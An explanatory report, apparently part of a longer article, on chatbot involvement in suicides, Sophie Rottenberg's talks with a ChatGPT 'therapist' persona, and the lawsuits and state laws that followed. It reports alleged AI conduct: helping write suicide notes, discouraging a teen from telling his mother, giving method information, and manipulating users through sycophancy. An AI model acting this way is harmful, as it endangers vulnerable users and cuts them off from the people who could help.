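The comparison is a little unfair to the clinicians because the researchers asked them what would happen if the patient went untreated, and many patients presumably then received treatment. If a clinician's correct warning leads to care that prevents the outcome, the prediction is counted as wrong. Even so, adding the clinician's judgment to the patient's answers barely improved the predictions.

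This result complicates the comparison between Harry and a therapist. Asking structured questions and scoring the answers does not seem to require a human, and ChatGPT could have asked Rottenberg most of those questions. But even a good score leaves a lot of uncertainty. Among the roughly one quarter of patients whom the best short model rated most at risk, 31% attempted suicide within a month.

Machine learning has not solved the problem either. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies and found the algorithms no better than older risk scales. The difficulty is that suicide is rare, which is also why false alarms are so common in ChatGPT's alerts. A test's high-risk result might be ten times as common among people who later die by suicide as among those who don't. Among people discharged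 from a hospital after self-harm, about 2% die by suicide within a year, so the odds are 1 to 49. A high-risk result raises them to 10 to 49, or a 17% chance. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, the same result raises the chance to only 0.1%.

Spittal and colleagues therefore advise against using such scores to decide who gets treatment after self-harm. They recommend that every patient receive an assessment of their needs, treatment for whatever is raising their risk, and follow-up care. This is close to how Whiteside would have questioned Rottenberg. Her questions might have uncovered the shame and the reasons for hiding it, which a clinician can address, but they would not have produced a probability.

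### Whether a hospital stay would have helped

Reiley wrote in The New York Times that a human therapist might have encouraged her daughter to enter a hospital, or had her committed, and that nobody can know whether this would have saved her. Researchers don't know whether hospitalizing suicidal people prevents suicide in general. *Suicide-preventive compulsory admission is not a proportionate measure*, which argues against compulsory admission, notes that no controlled study has shown that hospitalization prevents suicide, but acknowledges that such studies are difficult to carry out.

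*Beyond risk* reports that the suicide rate in the first three months after discharge from hospital is about 100 times the global average, and about 200 times for patients admitted because of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Hospitals admit the people who are already in most danger, so these figures do not show that hospitals cause the deaths.

Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, tried to get around this problem with records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some physicians there commit more of the patients they evaluate than others, so whether some patients are committed depends on who is on duty. The researchers estimated the effect of commitment on these borderline patients by comparing the patients of physicians who commit more often with those of physicians who commit less often. Borderline patients make up about 43% of everyone evaluated, according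 to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

The researchers' *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization* reports that, for these borderline patients, commitment raised the risk of dying by suicide or drug overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. That would be about ten additional deaths per 1,000 such patients. The study did not estimate the effect on patients whom every physician would commit.

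In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, the writer Freddie deBoer disputes the paper's method. The comparison is valid only if patients reach physicians more or less at random and physicians affect patients' later outcomes only by deciding whether to commit them. He doubts both assumptions. The second does look fragile, because a physician who commits fewer people may also be better at calming them or arranging other care.

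The result is also hard to apply to Rottenberg. The researchers suggest that commitment may do harm by making people lose their earnings and housing, but after mid-December she had no job and was living with her parents. The combined count of suicides and overdoses fits her case poorly too.

Research on American veterans is somewhat closer to her situation. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, an April 2026 review, describes a study in which patients who had attempted suicide within the past day made fewer attempts over the next year if a hospital admitted them. Admission made no such difference for patients who had only suicidal thoughts. Rottenberg's published messages describe thoughts and a plan but no attempt. This evidence would have given a therapist who heard her November message good reason to try intensive outpatient care first and reserve admission for a time when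 she could not stay safe at home, as may have happened on the night of December 14.

### Whether therapists must report a suicidal patient

In her essay, Reiley wrote that most therapists work under a code of ethics that includes "mandatory reporting rules." She told RNZ that when a patient has a suicide plan, a therapist "has to escalate that" by encouraging a hospital stay, having the patient committed or alerting the authorities. Coverage has repeated the idea that a human therapist would have had to report her daughter.

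The main professional codes and laws are less strict than that.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it says about a patient in danger of suicide |
|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association ethics code | Psychologists | Permits disclosure without consent to protect the patient, where the law allows it |
| National Association of Social Workers code | Social workers | Lifts confidentiality when disclosure is necessary to prevent serious, foreseeable and imminent harm |
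| American Counseling Association code | Counselors | Lifts confidentiality when disclosure is required to protect a client from serious and foreseeable harm |
| Federal health privacy rule (HIPAA) | Most health care providers | Permits a warning to someone who can help prevent a serious and imminent threat |
| New York Mental Hygiene Law, section 9.46 | Physicians, psychologists, registered nurses and licensed clinical social workers | Requires a report to a local mental health official if the patient is likely to cause serious harm to themselves or others |
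| New York Mental Hygiene Law, section 9.39 | Hospitals | Permits emergency admission for up to 15 days if mental illness is likely to result in serious harm |

Only section 9.46, which New York passed in 2013 as part of a firearms law, requires a therapist to report. The therapist reports to the county's director of community services. If the director agrees that the danger is likely, the patient's name and other identifying details go to a state agency, which checks whether the patient has a firearms license that should be suspended or revoked. The section does not require the therapist to call the patient's family or the police, and it protects therapists who decide in good faith, whether or not they report.

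Civil commitment laws work similarly. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* notes that they "typically authorize" hospitalization when mental illness makes someone a danger to themselves. Clinicians decide when to use that power. "Mandatory reporting" usually refers to suspected child abuse, where the law leaves much less room for judgment.

Reiley is still right that a therapist who heard a suicide plan with a date could not carry on as before. Therapists owe their patients competent care, and one who did nothing could face a malpractice suit or lose their license. But a therapist can meet that duty without breaking confidentiality, for example by making a safety plan, scheduling more frequent sessions, referring the patient to a psychiatrist, or calling her parents with her permission. Encouraging the patient to enter a hospital, one of Reiley's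 three examples, also involves no disclosure without her consent.

If Rottenberg had sent her November message to a therapist in New York, the therapist would probably have asked to bring in her parents. If she had refused, the therapist would have had to judge whether her plan was serious and imminent enough to tell them anyway, given that it was three weeks away and she said she did not want to carry it out. Good therapists could disagree about that. Section 9.46 might well have required a report to the county, but her parents would not have heard about it. If she was still living in another state, that state's rules would have applied.

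No rule can make a therapist act on something the patient has not disclosed. Relatives can sometimes tell the therapist instead, because confidentiality restricts only what the therapist may tell them. The published accounts do not establish whether Rottenberg's therapist ever asked her directly about suicide.

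## Lawsuits and laws on chatbots and suicide, August 2025 to December 2026

Reiley did not intend to sue OpenAI. She considers ChatGPT a faulty product but does not blame it for her daughter's death. In an American court, a family suing over a death has to show both that the product was defective or the company careless and that this helped cause the death. Regulation suits her position better than a lawsuit because a legislature can require safer products without determining what caused any one death.

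Many other families have sued. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 American lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots, many of them involving children.

### What a family has to prove

Most of the suits over suicides combine several claims. Under strict product liability, a company is responsible for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. In California, a plaintiff can prove a defective design by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design's risks outweigh its benefits. For failure to warn, the plaintiff must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger that ordinary users would not recognize, and did not tell them. Negligence requires proof that the company did not take reasonable care.

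Plaintiffs allege unlicensed practice mainly to support other claims. California requires a license to practice psychology, and some families argue that a chatbot practices without one when it counsels a suicidal user. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a court may presume that a company was negligent if it broke a safety law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that plaintiffs relied on the doctrine in four of eight early cases against OpenAI.

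A suit from October 2026 applies the same idea to medicine. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure drug. Rottenberg also asked Harry about drugs and doses, though nobody has reported that the answers harmed her.

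A lawsuit over Harry would test the unlicensed practice claim, because ChatGPT introduced itself to Rottenberg as her personal therapist. OpenAI could reply that she had written or pasted in the role herself and knew she was talking to software. Even if a court agreed that this was unlicensed therapy, her family would still have to connect it to her death.

In California, a jury decides whether the defect or carelessness was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the harm. A substantial factor is more than a remote or trivial contribution, and generally the harm would not have happened without it. Causation is harder to prove in cases of suicide, because courts have traditionally regarded suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions, for example when a hospital had a duty to protect a patient.

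Nally v. Grace Community Church, a 1988 decision by the California Supreme Court, could help OpenAI. The parents of a 24-year-old man who died by suicide had sued the church whose pastors counseled him. The court held that counselors who are not therapists have no general duty to prevent a suicide or to refer the person to a professional. It worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering help and from seeking it. Families suing OpenAI can answer that a company selling subscriptions is not a pastor, and that a manufacturer's responsibility for a defective product does not depend on a counseling relationship.

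Statistics could in principle help to prove causation. Lawyers in cases about drugs and chemicals sometimes estimate the probability that an exposure caused a particular person's illness as

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

where RR, the relative risk, is how many times as common the illness is among exposed people as among similar people who were not exposed. Suppose that 15 in 10,000 people who confide in a chatbot die by suicide, and 10 in 10,000 otherwise similar people who do not. (These figures are invented.) RR is 1.5, so the chatbot would account for a third of the deaths among its users, which is too few to make it the likelier explanation of any one of them. The probability exceeds 50% only if RR is above 2.

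No study has measured this relative risk for chatbots. The formula also assumes that chatbots prevent no deaths. Families rely on the chat messages, which can be much stronger evidence than an average. If a chatbot gave someone dangerous information and the person used it, a jury can follow the connection directly.

Rottenberg's published messages would not give her family that kind of evidence. ChatGPT wrote or revised her note, but she seems to have asked for this after deciding to die, so it is hard to argue that the note changed the outcome. Reiley's theory is that confiding in Harry relieved the pressure to tell anyone else. To win on that theory, the family would have to prove that her daughter would otherwise have spoken up, and that this would have saved her. OpenAI's lawyers would quote Reiley's own statements that nobody can know.

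### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, the day the company published its outline of ChatGPT's safeguards. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April at age 16. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. It also claims unfair business practices, including the unlicensed practice of psychology.

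The Raines allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, then began telling it about suicidal thoughts in November 2024, the same month as Rottenberg's message about Thanksgiving. They allege that it later gave him information about methods, discouraged him from telling his mother, and offered to help with a note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages and that nobody at the company acted on them. If they prove these claims, their case will be much stronger than one based on Rottenberg's published log, in which ChatGPT sometimes urged her to contact people and never discouraged her from doing so.

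OpenAI answered in court on November 25, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but wrote that it "was not caused by ChatGPT." It argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had looked for information elsewhere, had told people who ignored him, had avoided safeguards by presenting his questions as fiction, and had broken the terms of use.

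The earlier suicidal thoughts are OpenAI's best argument on causation, but an incomplete one, because a product can push someone already in danger closer to death. The 100 referrals are evidence that the company took some care, but they also mean that ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times and then continued the conversation.

The argument based on the terms of use looks weaker. Misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if the misuse was unforeseeable. OpenAI says it has trained its models on how to respond to self-harm since early 2023, so it expected some users to bring up suicide.

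### Suits over the deaths of adults

Raine is the best-known case, but three of the five people who died in the early group of suits that the Volokh Conspiracy describes were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. Their situations are closer to Rottenberg's, because parental controls and age limits would not have protected them.

The 23-year-old was Zane Shamblin. According to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a note on the case by the law firm McGuireWoods, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused both mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. This claim goes much further than Reiley's, possibly for a legal reason. Under an older line of California decisions, a careless defendant can be liable for a suicide if the carelessness caused a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse.

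Kristie Carrier, a Canadian, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on June 11, 2026, over the suicide of her daughter, Alice. Alice had confided in ChatGPT on the night she died, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4o, which was also ChatGPT's main model when Rottenberg used it.

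Carrier's claims are product liability, negligence, wrongful death and unfair competition. Besides damages, she wants the court to make OpenAI turn on a range of safeguards for users by default, according to Tech Justice Law's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI*, a press release from her lawyers. Her lawyers blame rushed development for the lack of such safeguards and of any warning about psychological dependence. Such an order could matter to adults like Rottenberg, since Trusted Contact, the one feature that would alert another person, works only for users who set it up.

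The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges in a federal lawsuit that ChatGPT's design contributed to his suicide. A separate state case concerns his mother's death. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, sued Google in March 2026, alleging that Gemini encouraged him to commit mass violence before he died by suicide. According to NPR, Google responded that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline.

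A newer case raises Reiley's main question, whether a chatbot should have to tell someone. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, in April 2026. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that he alleges ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias wrote about killing himself. He also alleges that it helped Mathias schedule social media posts to appear after his death. If that is true, ChatGPT repeated its failure with Rottenberg's note more than a year later, after OpenAI had retrained its models.

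### Whether ChatGPT is a product and its replies are speech

OpenAI argues in the San Francisco cases that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News. Strict liability covers only products, so if the court agrees, the families would have to prove that the company was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, which favors OpenAI. The families say their complaint is about design choices, such as favoring emotional intimacy over safety.

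In 2025, a Florida judge, Anne Conway, took a middle position in the suit Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Conway let Garcia's product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas expressed in it. That distinction is hard to apply in practice. A memory feature or a missing alarm is design, but a particular reply to a suicidal user is both words and the output of a design.

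Conway also rejected the company's free speech defense at that stage. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech," according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations*. Her decision let the case continue but did not determine who was right, and it does not bind the California court. Character.AI settled with Garcia and other families in January 2026, so no jury decided what caused Setzer's death.

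Critics of the suits think the threat of damages will make people afraid to publish. One told Bloomberg Law, in *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, that creators should not have to fear juries because of harmful acts by "a tiny fraction of the audience." The argument works better for novels and songs, which are the same for everyone, than for a private reply to someone who has just written that she plans to die. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, pointed out that the First Amendment does not protect all speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

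Internet companies often rely on a different defense, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI itself publishes ChatGPT's output. OpenAI might answer that the user supplied Harry's instructions, but this argument seems unlikely to succeed because the instructions contained none of the replies Reiley objects to.

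### Where the cases stood in December 2026

MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until the court had assigned a trial judge. Coordination lets one judge decide shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, without merging the cases. Some plaintiffs are suing over their own delusions, which they say ChatGPT reinforced, rather than over a death, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

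The trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1 he had 33 cases. Appointing lead lawyers is an early step, and whether ChatGPT is a product was still in dispute.

| Case | Person who died | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
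| Raine v. OpenAI | Adam Raine, 16 | Coordinated in San Francisco, no verdict |
| Shamblin v. OpenAI | Zane Shamblin, 23 | Coordinated in San Francisco, no verdict |
| Carrier v. OpenAI | Alice Carrier, an adult | Filed in San Francisco in June 2026, no verdict |
| Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation | Stein-Erik Soelberg, an adult | In federal court, where a judge refused in April 2026 to pause it |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Settled in January 2026 |

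Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that, in the Soelberg case, Judge Richard Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve every issue. A federal court may therefore decide some of the same questions first. No court had yet decided whether ChatGPT helped cause any of these deaths, so the families' claims about its role remained allegations.

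State governments have also sued. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe suits that eight attorneys general filed on October 14, 2026, from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. This charge avoids much of the difficulty over causation, because a state can concentrate on whether the company's public statements were true and does not have to show why a particular person died.

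The attorneys general give examples of ChatGPT assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it. They also say it manipulates users and makes them dependent through sycophancy and imitation of human emotion. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. These cases are closer to Reiley's view that the product is faulty than the wrongful death suits are, although they emphasize children and parents.

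### The laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots

Reiley has called for regulation. In her essay, she raised two measures, reporting danger to someone who could intervene and withholding advice until the user completes a safety plan. The laws below all came after her daughter's death, and none of them requires either measure.

Illinois acted first after that summer's reports about AI therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or otherwise offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

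MLex summarized the Illinois act as a prohibition on unlicensed AI therapy chatbots, but it may not cover a chatbot like ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not advertise as therapy. Illinois's regulators or courts would have to decide whether ChatGPT "provides" therapy when a user pastes in a persona prompt. If it does, ChatGPT would have had to refuse to be Harry. The act would not have required it to mention a crisis line or ask about a suicide plan, and Rottenberg could have had much the same conversations without calling it Harry.

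Utah's law on mental health chatbots, passed earlier in 2025, relies more on disclosure. Companies must tell users they are talking to AI and limit advertising in the conversation, and they gain a defense in court if they adopt a detailed safety policy. The law covers chatbots that a company presents as therapy or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. ChatGPT also fits this definition poorly, since Rottenberg's belief that it could help came from a stranger's prompt on Reddit.

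New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. It would have been the most relevant law in Sophie Rottenberg's last weeks, when she lived in Ithaca. Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal statements and refer users to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

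Harry may not fit the law's definition of an AI companion, which is a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalize the conversation, asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Harry clearly did the last of these. ChatGPT had an optional memory feature by then, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether Rottenberg used it. Harry asked what was weighing on her only after she wrote that she felt terrible, which may not count as unprompted. OpenAI could also argue that ChatGPT falls under the law's exemption for systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

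California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, is broader. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs," including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. This definition depends more on what a chatbot can do than on what its makers intended. The law exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but a court could easily find that the exemption does not apply to ChatGPT, because it also chats with users about loneliness.

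SB 243 requires a company to have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicidal content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The company must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals its chatbot made. The law requires break reminders every three hours only for users the company knows are minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

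If SB 243 had applied to Rottenberg, ChatGPT's first published reply about suicide would have met the duty to refer, since it included the 988 number, but the November reply, as published, would not have. The suicide note is a harder case because the protocol should very likely prevent such content, but the law does not require the protocol to succeed every time. A family suing under the law would also have to show that the violation caused the injury, a problem Reiley avoided by not suing.

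Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 243, said the issue hit especially close to home after Adam Raine's death, according to Tech Policy Press' *States step in where Congress stalls on AI safeguards for kids*. The law's special protections for minors reflect that concern. The duties that would have applied to a 29-year-old are more limited, and mostly require something ChatGPT was already doing.

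### The state laws of 2026 and the GUARD Act

Legislators introduced many more bills in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in the year. By June, 11 states had passed laws on chatbots that interact with consumers, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026). Besides California and New York, they were Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

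Most of these laws combine a notice that the user is talking to AI with safety protocols and extra rules for minors. Washington's and Oregon's laws, which take effect in January 2027, include duties to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to crisis services. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, writes that rights to sue, reporting duties and limits on design are also spreading. But an adult who confides in a general-purpose chatbot would mainly get a notice and a hotline number, and only where the state's definition covers that chatbot.

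The federal GUARD Act passed a Senate committee in April 2026 but had not become law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, mainly to keep AI companions away from minors. As introduced, the bill would require companies to verify every user's age and every chatbot to disclose that it is not human at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes. Companies could face penalties of up to $100,000, including for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that encourages suicide.

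The bill is the only one in the table below whose definition of a companion expressly mentions therapeutic communication. It would also forbid any chatbot to claim, directly or indirectly, to be a licensed professional such as a therapist. ChatGPT might have broken that rule by introducing Harry as Rottenberg's personal therapist. Under the bill, she would have had to prove her age to use ChatGPT, and she would have seen the reminder several times in a long evening of conversation. But she already knew that Harry was software, and people seem to confide in chatbots partly because they are software.

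| Law or bill | In force | Would it have covered ChatGPT as Harry? | What it would have required for an adult | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | August 2025 | Uncertain, because OpenAI does not market ChatGPT as therapy | No AI therapy without a licensed professional | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York companion law | November 2025 | Uncertain, because all three parts of the definition must fit | Efforts to detect suicidal statements, crisis referral, reminders that it is AI | Up to $15,000 a day |
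| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Probably | A published protocol against suicidal content, crisis referral, yearly reports from 2027 | Private suits for losses or $1,000 per violation |
| Washington and Oregon laws | January 2027 | Depends on how courts read the exemptions | Detection of suicidal statements, crisis referral | Consumer protection enforcement in Washington, private suits in Oregon |
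| GUARD Act, as introduced | Not law | Yes | Age check, reminders that it is AI, no claim to be a licensed therapist | Up to $100,000 per violation |

Every state law in the table except Illinois's relies on referring users to a crisis service. Referral is cheap and sensible, but there is little evidence that it leads people to contact anyone, and Rottenberg received such a referral. A law could instead require a chatbot to ask directly about safety, or to invite each adult to name a contact when opening an account. A regulator could check either requirement by testing the product. In October 2025 MLex noted that none of the new chatbot laws required risk assessments or audits, so states largely depend on companies to report how well their own protocols work.

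Congress could still override the state laws. The Trump administration wants a single national framework for AI, but asked Congress to leave state laws on child safety alone, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). That exception would protect rules about teenagers, but may not cover the parts of the New York and California laws that apply to adults.

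### The dispute over general-purpose chatbots

In September 2026 NPR reported that Google was drafting chatbot laws around the country. Technology companies had contributed heavily to many of the state bills. Some of the bills that had taken effect, or soon would, would exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots. NPR reporter Katie McQue wrote that bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely follow SB 243, which consumer advocates consider friendly to the industry.

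Parents have been lobbying the same legislatures. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died by suicide in 2023 after using Character.AI, approached Colorado lawmakers about protecting minors. The company settled with her family in January 2026.

A law's exemptions can come from its definition of a companion, as in New York, or from its rules about who counts as a minor. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes bills in Hawaii and Arizona that take the second approach. Hawaii's bill applies its disclosure rules for children only when a company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, and Arizona's only when the minor has an account. Some safety advocates say that a company could ignore strong signs that a user is a child. The bills also leave enforcement to attorneys general, who often have to ask their legislatures for money.

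The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objects to these provisions, but on different grounds. Companies are reasonably concerned about any rule based on guesses about users' ages, since the obvious way to be certain is to collect more information about everyone.

There are also respectable arguments for exempting general-purpose chatbots altogether. Most people use them for homework, code and email, and a duty designed for companion apps could burden millions of conversations that have nothing to do with feelings. Companion apps also did far worse than GPT-5.5 in the tests by Liao and colleagues. A legislator who could regulate only one kind of product might well start with companion apps.

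But the number of people at risk matters as well as the risk per conversation. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and an exemption for ChatGPT would leave all of them without the law's protection. Rottenberg's log also shows that the categories fit poorly. She used the same chatbot to edit her résumé, name a puppy and write about wanting to die, and a paragraph of instructions was enough to make it act as a therapist.

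A legislature could avoid the problem by requiring any chatbot open to the public, whatever its makers call it, to respond safely when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. A company would then have no reason to argue about whether its product is a companion, and the rule would not affect conversations about homework or code.

More than 70 organizations have endorsed the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law that would classify all chatbots as products. It compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails. The law would remove OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, but the family would still have to prove causation, which is harder for a suicide than for a house fire.

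### Free speech, privacy and access to help

Governments can usually require a company to state plain facts, such as that a chatbot is not human, and a crisis number is close to that. The free speech objection would be much stronger against a rule that forbids a chatbot to discuss suicide, because it would also affect novelists, historians and people who are grieving. SB 243's duty to prevent "suicide content" could have this effect if companies interpret it broadly.

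The duties that Reiley favors raise a privacy problem, because a company has to scan private conversations to detect suicidal statements. The GUARD Act would add age checks for all adults, perhaps with an identity document. Someone ashamed of suicidal thoughts may be unwilling to type them into an account that carries their legal name. California's annual reports are less intrusive, since companies submit totals and are not allowed to include information that identifies users.

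The last objection is that strict rules could take away help people are using. Reiley grants that some users benefit, and dozens of participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues said AI often helped them stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges. A ban on AI therapy would not remove many people's reasons for choosing a chatbot, such as the fear of being a burden, so some would probably move to a product whose makers ignore the law.

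Large damages could have a similar effect. A company that fears a lawsuit over every conversation about suicide has reason to end such conversations at the first sign of danger and give only a hotline number. That might have led someone like Rottenberg, who had told no one else, to call a friend, or it might have taken away the only place where she was writing about it. Legislators can reduce this incentive by protecting companies that follow a tested procedure. Utah gives similar protection to companies with a safety policy, and New York gives it to therapists who decide in good faith whether to report a patient. This protection would be worthwhile only if the procedure included asking the user about the danger and helping them reach a person.
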